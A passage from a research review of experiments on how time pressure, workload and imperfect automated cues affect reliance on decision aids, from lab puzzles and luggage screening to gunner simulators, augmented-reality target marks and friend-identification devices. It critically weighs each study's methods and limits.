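| Alien medicines, advice first | 51% | 66% | 70% | 74% | 77% |
| Luggage, 2021 | 85% | 91% | 85% | 83% | 89% |

(For faces, "alone" means the first answer. The luggage figures are estimates that assume the aid lowered accuracy equally in both groups.)

Time pressure widened the AI's lead over people from 4 points to 19 in the medicine puzzles, so people under time pressure had much more reason to accept its advice. In the luggage task, time pressure only lowered people's performance to the level of the aid. Rieger and colleagues similarly say that it was functional for their participants not to depend on the aid too much. They add that Rice's experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid.

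In the face-matching experiment, the system was far more accurate than the participants at every viewing time, and they would have done best to accept nearly all of its answers. Their final accuracy was below 80%, so they must have rejected many correct answers. If time pressure made them rely more on the system, it would have reduced their algorithm aversion.

Tunstall and Rice tested the effect of difficulty directly by varying it in a single experiment. Hua and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They first ran their experiment with an easier set of faces, and the results were in the same direction but not statistically significant, perhaps because people made too few errors for the system to correct.

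### The cost of checking

People can only avoid bad advice by checking it, and checking was much harder in some of these tasks than in others. In the 2021 luggage study, the aid labelled each bag "safe" or "threat" but did not mark a location. To check a "safe" label, participants had to search the whole bag, which was as much work as having no aid. They could confirm a correct "threat" label as soon as they found the weapon, but they had to search the whole bag to rule out a false one.

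The AI's advice on the alien puzzles was easier to check because it came with a reason, a symptom that led to the recommended medicine. Participants could follow that reasoning without working through all the rules. But this would show only whether the medicine worked, and they would have had to look at the alternatives to find out that it was second-best. That may be one reason hurried participants accepted so many flawed recommendations. In the face-matching experiment, participants could not check the advice because the faces had gone by the time it appeared. A gunner is in the same position if a man steps back from a window before the mark appears on the screen.

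The closest test of this explanation is *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft). Participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject a machine's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. The researchers also varied how well participants could see what the advice was based on (the machine's transparency). Greater transparency made participants more accurate at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They were less accurate when they had only 12 seconds, and greater transparency did not prevent this.

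Tatasciore and Loft infer that haste can interfere with how people process the extra information. An explanation takes time to read, so it may not make a check quicker. None of these experiments ran the stricter test of varying only how long a check takes, for example by making people wait either one or four seconds for a magnified view.

### Advice before or after one's own look

Researchers have tested the timing of advice more directly than the time and effort needed to check it. In their 2020 luggage experiments, Rieger and Manzey found that an aid protected people from the effects of haste only if its advice came after they had looked for themselves. They compared two separate experiments, whereas Swaroop and colleagues randomly assigned people within a single experiment to get the advice either before or after looking.

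In the alien puzzles, both orders protected accuracy about equally well. Hurried people took 41 seconds on average to answer when the advice came first and 55 when it came second. For these reasons, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in emergency medicine, suggests that showing advice first may be better under time pressure. But hurried people also followed a larger share of the flawed recommendations when the advice came first. Time pressure raised this share by 18 percentage points with advice first and by 8 with advice second. Based on the standard errors, the 10-point difference between these increases is uncertain by about 9 points, so it could be due to chance.

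A third group in the same experiment got advice first, advice second or no advice, chosen at random for each puzzle. This group followed 50% of the flawed recommendations without time pressure and 44% with it, so time pressure does not always increase dependence on advice. The random order also let the researchers compare how the same people did when advice came first and when it came second. Among participants under time pressure who tended to follow flawed advice, the average score on hard puzzles was about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came second.

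Time pressure may also have different effects at different stages of a decision. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) had people give an initial answer, then see the AI's advice and reconsider. They shortened the time for each stage separately. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time for the initial answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider usually reduced it.

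These findings suggest that people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer they already have, because changing it takes time. They may stay close to advice that comes first, but run out of time to accept advice that comes after they have answered for themselves. Swaroop and colleagues similarly suggest that when advice comes first, people start from the machine's answer, adjust it as they think, and stop adjusting too early when time is short.

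The pathology experiment fits this account if we treat it as a case where the advice came first, since the experts had made their own estimates at least two weeks before they saw the AI's. They gave the AI's estimates more weight under the countdown.

The order in which people received the advice can't explain all of these results. In the 2021 luggage study, the advice came first and time pressure did not make people depend more on the aid, probably because the aid was no more accurate than they were. In the study of simulated medical images, people searched less when they had the aid, so they seem to have received its advice before they finished searching. That aid still protected them from the effects of time pressure, unlike the aid in the luggage experiment where the advice came first.

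### One deadline for each decision or one for many

In the 2021 luggage study, every bag had its own time limit, so participants couldn't save time on an easy bag and use it on a hard one. In the alien puzzles, people had 20 minutes to treat as many patients as possible, so accepting a recommendation quickly left more time for the next patient. The missile planners also had to divide a fixed time among many assignments. A shared deadline therefore gives people a reason to accept advice even on cases they could have handled alone.

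This might help to explain why dependence rose in the puzzles and the missile planning but not in the luggage task, though none of these experiments tested it directly. The puzzles had both kinds of countdown at once, so the researchers could not separate their effects. In the simulated medical images, Rieger and Manzey either changed the time pressure from one image to the next or kept it the same for a whole block, and got the same result both ways. This suggests that people don't need a steady pace for the aid to protect them, but it leaves open what they would do if they could move time from one image to another.

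A vehicle crew has both kinds of deadline. A man may be visible at a window for three seconds, however quickly the crew checks the rest of the street. The crew also has many windows to cover, so accepting one mark leaves more time for the next. Experiments that set a separate time limit for each image leave out this second reason to follow the machine, so they may underestimate how much a busy crew would depend on it.

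## Simulated vehicle crews with automated target cues

People in the laboratory experiments usually had one task and a time limit set by a researcher. A vehicle crew more often runs short of time because the vehicle is moving, someone is shooting at it, or the crew has other work to do. Simulator studies can recreate these conditions, and they come closer than other published experiments to the situation of a crew watching a street with software that marks targets. But hardly any of them vary the time available while keeping everything else the same, so they provide more evidence about the effects of being busy than about the effects of having less time.

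### What people miss on a camera display

The US Army has been developing displays that use cameras to show a crew everything around the vehicle. Metcalfe, Cosenzo and colleagues (2010), in *Human Dimension Challenges to the Maintenance of Local Area Awareness*, had people use a 360-degree display during a patrol through a simulated town and report anything they thought was a threat. Whether people missed a threat depended mostly on the threat itself. They were most likely to miss threats that were far away, behind the vehicle or visible only briefly, and some results suggested that inconspicuous threats were also harder to find.

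The finding on brief threats agrees with Burke's shooting experiment, in which cadets hit fewer enemy figures when the figures stayed up for less time. But a threat that appears only briefly on a patrol may also be partly hidden or off to one side, so time alone may not explain the misses.

Metcalfe and colleagues suggest that software may eventually have to process the images in real time to compensate for the limits of human attention. It would probably help most with threats behind the vehicle, because nobody is looking there. It would help less with a distant man, because the software would have the same few pixels to work with as the crew. When a threat appears only briefly, a cue is useful only if the gunner can turn to the right place before the man disappears.

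### Cues that are always right

Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory ran the most detailed experiments on gunners with automated cues. The Army was planning a tank with a crew of three, none of whom was assigned to control the platoon's ground robot. A computer model of the crew's workload indicated that the gunner had the most spare capacity, but that dealing with the robot would sometimes stop the gunner from looking for targets. In the team's first simulator experiment, gunners found about 30% fewer targets when they also had to handle a robot.

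Chen's chapter *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes an experiment on how automated target cues affected gunners' performance. Twenty students rode in a simulated tank along a 4.3-kilometre route for about 15 minutes, passing ten uniformed, armed enemy soldiers and ten unarmed civilians. They had to turn the sight with a joystick, shoot the enemies and call out the civilians. On a second screen, they used a robot to look for targets elsewhere. Every 33 seconds, a recorded voice also gave them a small problem, such as working out the enemy's direction from the robot.

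In some runs, a simulated aid indicated the direction of each enemy to the nearest 45 degrees, using a belt with eight small vibrating motors, alone or together with a symbol on a diagram of the vehicle. As the gunner turned the sight, the vibration moved around the waist, and when it reached the navel the enemy should have been in view. The aid made no errors and never pointed to a civilian.

With the cues, participants found more than 84% of the enemies, significantly more than without them. They also did better at finding targets while driving the robot and at answering the questions, and they rated their workload lower. But they noticed only 28% of the civilians, compared with 45% when they had no aid.

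Chen attributes this drop to over-reliance on the aid. It could also be a reasonable use of limited attention, since the enemies mattered more and the other tasks improved. Either way, a gunner who notices fewer civilians knows less about who is near the target. The drop fits the prediction that prominent cues draw attention away from whatever they don't mark. It doesn't show that cued gunners would miss more unmarked enemies, because the aid in this experiment marked every enemy.

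In *The Effect of Audio and Tactile Cues on Soldier Decision Making* (Savick, Elliott and colleagues, 2008), ten soldiers acted as a tank's commander and gunner in a computer game while robots called for help through the screen, a sound or a vibrating belt. The soldiers responded fastest to the belt and rated their workload lowest with it. Most participants (65%) relied mainly or entirely on the belt, and only 15% on the screen. Vibration may suit gunners because their eyes are already busy. However, the signals were about robots that needed help, not about targets.

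### Losing the cues

A targeting aid may break down or be jammed by an enemy, so it matters how well gunners perform without an aid they are used to. Jobe and Witmer (1985), in *Effects of Target Acquisition and Prioritization Information on Gunner Simulator Performance*, tested this with 40 soldiers from tank crews. Each soldier fired two sessions of 50 rounds in an arcade-style simulator at enemy tanks that fired back. In some sessions, a display showed each enemy tank as a dot, coloured by how dangerous the tank was.

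| Display in first session | Display in second session | Times destroyed, first session | Times destroyed, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Yes | No | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| No | Yes | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| No | No | 14.4 | 12.4 |

Soldiers with the display fired their rounds sooner and lost their own tank less often, but they did not hit more enemies. Those who had the display only in the first session did worst. Jobe and Witmer suggest that soldiers should perhaps train without such a display first.

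The figures are weaker evidence of harm than they look. The soldiers who lost the display were searching without it for the first time, whereas those who never had it had already practised for a session. Soldiers in their first session without the display lost their tank about 16 times, which is closer to 20.6 than 12.4 is. The group that lost the display also seems to have had weaker gunners, because in the first session, when it still had the display, it did much worse than the other group that had one (10.7 against 5.6). The experiment is a good reason to practise without the aid, but it hardly shows that using an aid makes soldiers worse than they would have been without ever having one.

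The display was also unrealistically clear, because every dot was an enemy tank and the simulator contained no friendly vehicles. Even so, some soldiers kept looking back and forth between the display and the sight, which slowed them down and made them lose their tank more often.

### False alarms against misses

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, gave 24 other students aids that were often wrong. Half of the students had an aid prone to false alarms and the rest had one prone to misses. The students knew that the cues were unreliable. Both aids were right 60% of the time, but they made opposite errors:

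| Aid | Enemies signalled | Enemies missed | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Prone to misses | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The first aid never missed an enemy, but 8 of its 18 alerts were false. A gunner could safely leave the search to it but had to check each alert. The second aid's alerts were all correct, but an enemy was present in 8 of the 18 cases where it gave no alert, so the gunner had to keep searching.

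Earlier experiments with simulated drones had produced two conflicting accounts of how people respond when such aids make errors. On the first account, false alarms reduce only compliance (acting on alerts), and misses reduce only reliance (trusting that there is no target when the aid gives no alert). Misses should then harm people's other tasks most, because people take attention away from those tasks to watch for targets themselves. On the second account, false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, because they reduce people's trust in the whole system.

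In each run, participants did one of three robot tasks: watching video from a robot that drove itself, watching that video and also examining the robot's still images and reporting targets on a map, or driving the robot themselves.

| Aid | Robot task | Enemies found | Civilians noticed | Robot's targets found | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | Watching video | 78% | 33% | 91% | 80% |
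| Prone to false alarms | Examining images | 55% | 44% | 64% | 77% |
| Prone to false alarms | Driving | 64% | 32% | 77% | 78% |
| Prone to misses | Watching video | 61% | 58% | 91% | 87% |
| Prone to misses | Examining images | 53% | 47% | 74% | 81% |
| Prone to misses | Driving | 50% | 41% | 64% | 81% |

Participants found an average of 66% of the enemies with the aid prone to false alarms and 55% with the aid prone to misses. This difference was not statistically significant, but it became significant when Chen added comparable data from the experiment with perfect cues. One would expect people to find fewer enemies with the miss-prone aid if they relied to some extent on the absence of a cue as a sign that no enemy was there.

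But participants were far from fully reliant on the aids. A gunner who fired only when the miss-prone aid gave an alert would have found 20% of the enemies, and participants with that aid found more than twice as many. They also noticed more civilians than participants with the other aid (49% against 36%), as one would expect if they were watching the street themselves, but this difference wasn't significant either.

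The effect on the robot task was inconsistent. People driving the robot found more of its targets when the aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses, which fits the idea that misses harm other tasks by forcing people to keep watch. With the still images, the average was higher with the miss-prone aid, but not significantly. Chen and Terrence suggest that misses harm the other task only when it is demanding.

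The experiment had no group without an aid, so it cannot show whether either aid was better than none. Chen and Terrence cite an earlier review, which estimated that aids less than about 70% accurate are worse than no aid. Both aids in this experiment were 60% accurate.

The false alarms were also less dangerous than they would be on a street. They occurred when there was no target, so a participant who turned to look would find no enemy there. Real software is more likely to mark a man carrying a pipe, and the gunner then has to decide whether he is a threat. Chen and Terrence report how many enemies and civilians the participants found, but not how often they shot a civilian, so their results don't show whether a wrong cue makes gunners kill the wrong person.

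Half of the people along the route were enemies. More than half of the alerts from the aid prone to false alarms were correct, compared with 8% on the invented street, so gunners there would have much more reason to ignore the alerts.

### Who does better with which aid

The averages conceal a difference between people. Participants had filled in a questionnaire about how well they concentrate and switch between tasks, which researchers call *attentional control*. Chen and Terrence divided them at the middle score. Averaged over the three robot tasks, they found these shares of the enemies:

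| Attentional control | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 73% (5 people) | 50% (7 people) |
| High | 60% (7 people) | 62% (5 people) |

Chen and Terrence conclude that people with low attentional control relied on the aid both when it gave an alert and when it didn't. This helped them with the first of the two aids but hurt them with the second. People with high attentional control relied more on their own judgment, so they ignored some correct alerts from the first aid but kept searching when the second gave none. This difference could explain why earlier studies disagreed about which type of error does more harm.

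The two groups reported similar levels of trust in the aid. Such ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how much people will rely on a machine when they are busy.

A simpler explanation may be that people who find it hard to switch between tasks benefit from frequent reminders to look at the street, even when almost half of the reminders are wrong. The aid prone to false alarms gave 18 alerts in each run, and the other aid gave 2. If so, these people would have done better with the first aid without trusting it more than others did.

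The evidence for this pattern is weak. The analysis also divided participants by their ability to picture objects in space, which made eight groups, two with only one person each. One of these two people found every enemy in all three runs. Analyses of this kind usually give each group equal weight, so that person would count as much as the other four people with low attentional control and the same aid combined. This would raise the average for all five from 73% to 83%. Chen and Terrence report a similar, statistically significant pattern for civilians noticed, but their test result (F = 3.6) is below the roughly 4.5 needed for significance.

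The experiment suggests that the best setting for an aid may depend on who uses it, but it's too small to justify choosing gunners or settings on that basis. The participants were also students with a few hours of training, and experienced gunners may have learned when to look away from one task and check another.

### Busy gunners and hurried gunners

Neither of Chen's experiments with cues varied time pressure. The route, the length of the run and the number of targets stayed the same, and only the aid and the robot task changed. Participants rated their workload at 61 when they watched video, 70 when they examined images and 78 when they drove the robot. They must have had less time to watch the street when the robot kept them busy, but the robot task also took up their attention and memory, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of haste and overload.

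With the miss-prone aid, participants with low attentional control found 60% of the enemies while watching video, 49% while examining images and 40% while driving. Those with high attentional control found between 60% and 64% in all three tasks. Chen and Terrence take this as a sign that some people rely more on automation as their workload rises. The fall from 60% to 40% was statistically significant in Chen's later analysis, but the difference between the two groups was not.

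The fall may not be due to complacency, because gunners in the team's first experiment, who had no aid, also found fewer enemies as the robot task became harder. A busy gunner may miss an enemy because the aid's silence reassured him, or simply because he was looking at the other screen. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare people with and without the miss-prone aid under each robot task. If the aid makes people more complacent as the robot task gets harder, their performance should fall more steeply with it than without it.

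In the Belgian study *Cognitive Load and Automation in Armoured Vehicle Simulation* (2024), 11 people detected and engaged simulated targets using a prototype of a highly automated turret interface. In some scenarios they also had to listen to a series of items and compare each one with an earlier one. This extra task raised their workload ratings and changed their pupil size, but did not significantly change how well they dealt with targets. The researchers infer that the automation helped people cope. However, 11 people are too few to rule out a moderate decline in performance, and the researchers describe no comparison with a less automated turret, so the participants might have coped just as well without the automation.

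These simulations support the view that people with too much to do are more likely to miss what a machine has not pointed out. They don't establish that having less time to look makes a gunner more willing to accept a machine's mark. To test that, researchers would have to keep the gunner's tasks the same and change only how long each man stays at the window.

### Instructions from a voice

A cue can also be an instruction to fire. The US Army wants a future fighting vehicle to operate with a crew of no more than two, so a machine could give some of the instructions a crew member gives now. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) compared instructions from a person, a small humanoid robot and a computer voice. The 14 participants (five students, five officer cadets and four soldiers) looked at slides showing armed robots or drones and clicked a mouse to fire. The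 researchers warned them that the instructions could be wrong.

Participants correctly decided whether to fire 93% to 97% of the time, whether a person or the technology gave the instructions. The students mostly ignored the instructions, while the soldiers and cadets listened to the whole command before firing. In one scenario, the technology instructed participants to fire a heavy machine gun at an enemy within 1,000 metres of friendly troops. Trained participants recognised that they should not fire. They knew what the weapon could do, so they could reject the instruction without looking at the target again.

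Some soldiers fired after saying aloud that they should not. This may be another case of people failing to stop a response they know is wrong, like the mistaken shots in the research on inhibitory control, but with only four soldiers the evidence is anecdotal.

Participants had 20 seconds to respond to each slide, but everyone answered in time, so the limit probably put little pressure on them. The researchers could not compare response times between scenarios because the software mixed up the times. Camacho and colleagues do not report separately how often people followed wrong instructions, so the study cannot measure automation bias. It was a small pilot for a university class, and its abstract and results section contradict each other on whether the robot's instructions produced the lowest or the highest workload.

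### Sensor images in a training town

The simulators left out the physical effort of moving through a real place. In the field study *Close Target Reconnaissance* (2017), 22 men each walked two kilometres through a military training town, where they met civilians, suspects and mock roadside bombs. Each man carried a small display to hold to one eye. One group also used it to see images from an unmanned vehicle 20 to 50 metres ahead.

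Those images showed the men what they would reach in roughly 15 to 35 seconds at an ordinary walking pace. Yet the group with the images took longer to respond to threats and to work out what was happening around them. They also reported a higher workload, more frustration and more difficulty paying attention to their surroundings. The researchers attributed this partly to the novelty of the equipment and partly to how they had set it up.

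These men were on foot, and their display showed raw images with no targets marked, so they had to do all the searching and identifying themselves on a screen that took their eyes off the street. An automated cue might have spared them some of that work. The result is therefore a warning about extra displays more than about automation, and it applies to a vehicle commander whose target marks appear on a separate screen.

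More imagery can also help. In research described in Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *BGU Researchers Help U.S. Army Improve Intelligence Gathering*, people identified targets and worked out locations better with an interface that combined aerial and ground video. The results may differ because watching video was their main task, whereas the men in the training town also had to watch the street.

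The field study did not vary time pressure either; it compared men with and without images. The men had to respond to threats as they met them, so a slower response could have been dangerous in a real patrol. But the study cannot show whether having less time would have made them look at the display more or less.

### What armies are putting into vehicles

The US Army was still testing aided target recognition in armoured vehicles at the end of 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025), the manufacturer BAE Systems was preparing to use its AI target recognition at two upcoming Army exercises. It would be used on the Bradley, which carries infantry and fights alongside tanks, and the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, a tracked support vehicle. The 4th Infantry Division had already been testing other target recognition tools in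 a series of experiments called Ivy Sting.

The Army also wants such software in the vehicles that will replace its current ones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army to rely heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) in crew stations* lists aided target recognition that soldiers can adjust, voice assistants and head-worn displays among the technologies of interest. They are meant to help crews who have too much sensor information to handle. Smaller crews will need this help more. MilitarySpot's *Soldiers Stress Test the Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports that two-person crews managed to shoot, move and communicate in a 2020 Army experiment at Fort Carson, but the Army concluded that technology must reduce their mental burden during long operations.

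As of late 2026, no army appears to have published how often crews miss threats or raise false alarms with these systems' cues and without them. A manufacturer's figure for the software alone would not measure the crews' errors, because a gunner may reject correct marks, accept wrong ones or overlook people the software has not marked.

Simulators used in Army research can collect such data. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes Wingman, a simulator in which a human crew works with the real control software of a robotic vehicle on a gunnery task. Researchers and cadets at West Point used it to develop measures of trust between soldiers and machines. *Developing Digital Twins* (2025) proposes simulations for measuring soldiers' mental load while they direct robotic vehicles and use aided target detection. Measures of trust and mental load cannot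 replace error rates.

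## Experiments on target marks and identification aids that are sometimes wrong

The vibrating belt in Chen's experiments gave gunners a rough direction, whereas a mark drawn over the scene singles out one object. In a headset or a vehicle's sight, *augmented reality* software can draw a box, arrow or symbol over the real scene and keep it on the object as the viewer turns. A gunner can look straight at the marked object, but may look less at everything else and may take the mark as proof of what the object is.

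### What a mark does to attention

Cues that show where the target is shorten a search more than cues that describe it. In an experiment by Warden and colleagues, a perfect cue in the form of an arrow pointing to the target halved search time, saving 5 seconds. A small map with the target highlighted saved 4 seconds, and a picture of the target saved only 1. People using the map first have to work out where the highlighted spot lies in the view ahead, while people using the picture still have to search for the target.

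Cues can save time, but Warden and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which people with headset cues detected fewer of the high-priority threats that the cues did not indicate. In one of these experiments, the participants were soldiers and the cue was right 85% of the time. An arrow in the headset helped these soldiers more than a hand-held display did when the cue was right, but misled them more when it pointed to something that was not a target.

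Warden and colleagues tested this trade-off with 56 students, who wore a headset and searched a room for one of 48 objects made from coloured toy blocks. Before each search, they studied a picture of the target for five seconds. The cue, an arrow or a map, was always right for half the students. For the other half, the target was missing in 17% of searches, and the cue indicated a lookalike that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. The researchers had warned this group that the cues might be unreliable, and the students could report that the target was missing.

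With the arrow, students were right 89% of the time when the cue was right and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%. The map misled students about as much as the arrow did. Students took longer when the cue was wrong, so they sometimes seem to have sensed a problem. Most still chose the lookalike.

Warden and colleagues conclude that the most effective cue, the arrow, was also the one people followed most blindly. However, when the cues were wrong, the arrow pointed at the wrong object, while the picture still showed the true target, which was missing from the room. Students with the picture could also compare it with what they saw, while those with the arrow had to rely on memory. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from people's readiness to trust the arrow and how much from having no picture to check against. Showing an arrow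 together with a picture would help to separate the two.

Even with these errors, the arrow was worth having. Averaged over right and wrong cues, students with the arrow were correct about 76% of the time, compared with about 74% with the picture and 65% with no cue. If people kept following the arrow just as readily, it would have to be wrong nearly a third of the time before they did better without it:

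89% × (1 − q) + 13% × q = 65%, so q = 0.32

where q is the share of wrong cues. A crew would probably become more suspicious before then. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and picking the wrong toy costs far less than firing at the wrong man.

### False marks and missing marks

In Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, 140 students and online workers searched pictures of grassland for tanks and clicked on each one they found. A simulated aid marked objects with a tank symbol that hovered over them. Half of the participants had aids that left some tanks unmarked, and the other half had aids that also marked some houses. Everyone worked with six aids whose reliability ranged from 25% to 100%, and searched some pictures without marks.

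Even a few false marks made people perform worse than they did without an aid, whereas missing marks never did. People with false marks were more than four times as likely to miss tanks as people with missing marks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. They missed tanks even though every tank in their pictures was marked, so clicking on every mark would have found them all.

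As the aid got worse, the group with missing marks searched each picture for longer, while the group with false marks searched for less time. Monfort and colleagues suspect that the clutter of false marks made people give up. The group with false marks also became more likely to accept a false mark as these became more common, which is the opposite of the usual finding that people learn to ignore an alarm that is often false.

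Part of the difference may come from how the researchers built the pictures. They kept the total number of tanks and falsely marked houses at 36 for each aid. The false-mark group had 30 tanks to find and 6 marked houses to reject at 85% reliability, but 9 tanks and 27 marked houses at 25%. The other group always had 36 tanks. Tanks became rarer for the false-mark group as false marks increased, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. The experiment does not separate this effect from the distraction of the marks.

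Distance increased the harm from false marks. People missed more of the distant tanks and accepted more of the symbols over distant houses, presumably because they couldn't see well enough to check them. Monfort and colleagues cite earlier work by the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues in which an aid's errors affected performance only when the task was hard. They suggest that designers who can't make an aid reliable at long range might let it mark only close targets and have soldiers search for distant ones themselves.

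Participants' trust in the aids fell about as much with missing marks as with false ones, although false marks harmed performance much more. This matters because engineers are developing sensors that let soldiers choose how readily the aid marks something. A crew afraid of missing a threat may choose a setting that marks almost everything, and then miss more threats without realising why. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting the settings or training crews to use them.

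Their results seem to conflict with those of Chen and Terrence, whose gunners tended to find fewer enemies when the aid was prone to misses. The time available may explain the difference. Monfort's participants had no time limit, so they could make up for a missing mark by searching longer. Chen and Terrence's gunners could not search longer, because they were riding past the targets and also had a robot to look after. Missing marks may therefore harm a hurried crew's performance much more than the tank experiment suggests.

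### When every mark is wrong

In See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, people appeared to do worse with cues that were all wrong than with no cues. Twelve people searched 180 radar images for a mobile missile launcher, once with four boxes drawn by real detection software and once without. Every image showed the launcher parked near a truck and a communications van. The boxes could mark all three vehicles, only the launcher and the truck, or only background.

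Overall, people found the launcher in 79% of the images both with and without the boxes, and took about as long. The averages concealed large differences:

| Boxes | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | All sites | Time to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 5.5 s |
| Four on background | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 8.3 s |
| Launcher, truck and two on background | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 5.0 s |
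| All three vehicles and one on background | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.2 s |

See and colleagues conclude that having only false cues is worse than having no cues. But they compared the images on which the software failed with all the images viewed without boxes, rather than with those same images without boxes. The images on which the software failed may also have been harder for people. The table gives some reason to suspect that the images differed in difficulty. On open ground, people did best when every box was wrong and worst when all three vehicles had boxes, and it is hard to see why the boxes themselves would cause this.

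The boxes probably slowed people down, because they had to rule out four wrong places before searching elsewhere. Among scattered trees, correct answers took 14.5 seconds when all the boxes were wrong and 8.6 seconds without boxes. A crew with a three-second view would not have time for this extra checking.

The boxes also made people more confident but not more accurate. Among scattered trees, the boxes raised average confidence from 3.1 to 3.8 on a six-point scale, while accuracy was 63% without them and 62% with them. A more confident gunner may be less inclined to ask the commander for a second look.

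The number of false marks in each image also affects how much an aid helps. See and colleagues describe a 1986 radar study by Jauer and colleagues in which people found 67% of targets without an aid and the same share with an aid that produced three false marks per image. With one false mark per image they found 90%, and with none 93%. In later experiments by Entin and colleagues, people did better with an aid than without one even when it marked 40% of the non-targets, so there is no single number of false marks at which an aid stops being useful.

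### Boxes and highlights at a checkpoint

None of these experiments required a decision to shoot a person. Gardony and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, in which 40 US soldiers wore a virtual-reality headset and guarded the entrance to a base. In each trial, a virtual soldier walked towards them along a street, and they judged from his camouflage pattern whether he was friendly or hostile. They pressed one trigger to let him pass and another to shoot him.

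The researchers blended the friendly and enemy patterns to control how hard the decision was. Some uniforms had a pure pattern, some had 65% of the correct pattern, and some had only 51%, which was practically impossible to judge. About ten civilians were in view at any time. Participants also had to report a civilian who appeared in one of four windows, which tested how well they noticed things away from the approaching soldier.

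Each participant did the task with the soldier marked by a yellow box, marked by a soft yellow glow, and unmarked. The experimenters included the glow to try to keep the benefit of a mark while drawing less attention away from the rest of the scene. Medical researchers had found that conspicuous marks on scans can make people stop searching too early, especially when abnormalities are rare. On still images, a soft highlight had worked better than a hard one. To imitate the faults of real software, the experimenters also gave each civilian a one-in-three chance of being wrongly marked, so three or four civilians in view usually had a mark. They told participants to ignore those marks.

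*Target acquisition.* The marks did not help participants notice the approaching soldier sooner. They usually glanced at him in less than a second anyway. He could appear in only four places, so they had little need for a cue.

The marks made no clear difference to how often participants mistook friends for enemies or enemies for friends. Participants were wrong about 7% of the time with pure patterns, 12% with 65% patterns and 50% with 51% patterns. They misjudged 31% of friendly soldiers and 15% of enemies, so they leaned towards shooting. They let the soldier come slightly closer before deciding with the box (25.0 metres on average) than with the glow (27.3) or no mark (27.7).

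*Awareness of surroundings.* Participants reported the civilian in the window 87.5% of the time, and the marks had no overall effect on this. One result hinted at a problem with the glow. Participants with the glow reported the civilian 90% of the time when he appeared at a random moment, but 81% of the time when he appeared only after they were looking at the soldier. The glow also flickered, and several participants said it hurt their eyes. Participants rated the task as more frustrating with the glow (45 out of 100) than without a mark (36).

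These results are only partly reassuring, because a wrong mark could hardly cause a wrong shot in this task. The civilians wore no camouflage and stayed out of the soldier's path, and participants only had to judge the soldier. The mark also gave no information about whether the soldier was friendly. The experiment did not include an armed man the software had failed to mark, so it could not test whether people overlook unmarked enemies. The civilian in the window was a weak substitute, since he kept moving and appeared in 80% of the trials. A crew would look much less often at a window where nothing had happened all day.

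### Aids that recognise friends

Some aids are meant to show whether a target is friendly, which those boxes did not. A soldier points a device on the rifle at someone, and if that person is a friendly soldier with a working transponder on the helmet, the transponder replies. If nothing replies, the device reports "unknown", and as with vehicles, the target may still be a friend.

How a soldier should treat an "unknown" response depends on the mix of friends and enemies present and on how many friends the device recognises. Suppose a simulated battle has 50 friends and 50 enemies, and the device recognises 80% of friends and never mistakes an enemy for a friend. It will report "unknown" for all 50 enemies and 10 friends, so 83% of the unknowns are enemies. If it recognises only 40% of friends, 30 friends will be reported as "unknown", and 63% of the unknowns are enemies.

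According to signal detection theory, the aid should change the soldier's criterion for firing at an unknown person. If the soldier's sensitivity (d′) is 2 and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best criterion is 0 without the aid, about −0.8 with the better device and about −0.3 with the worse one. Researchers can therefore measure how much a person depends on the aid by how far their criterion shifts. Someone whose criterion shifts equally far with both devices isn't taking the devices' reliability into account.

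On a street, an "unknown" reading is almost no evidence that a person is hostile. If 20 friendly soldiers join the 1,000 people on the invented street and the better device recognises 16 of them, 1,004 people are still unknown, and only 5 of those are armed enemies. The device can protect friendly soldiers, but a crew that learned in a battle simulation to treat "unknown" as "probably hostile" would endanger everyone else.

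In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve US military police soldiers fired live rounds at friendly and enemy targets under time stress. The researcher varied how much light their goggles let through and how reliable the identification aid on the rifle was. Neither significantly changed how many enemies they missed. Using the aid did not noticeably slow them down, which the researcher had not expected. With only twelve soldiers, the trial could easily have failed to detect a real difference. The number of missed enemies also does not measure how often soldiers shot friends, the error such an aid exists to prevent.

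### Telling people how reliable the aid is

An obvious remedy for depending too much or too little on an aid is to tell people how often it is right. Justin Hollands, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, studied this with software that detects targets for a soldier with a rifle. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the researchers told participants how reliable the system was, usually between 50% and 100%, and whether it was more likely to detect soldiers or civilians. Participants then had to decide when to shoot.

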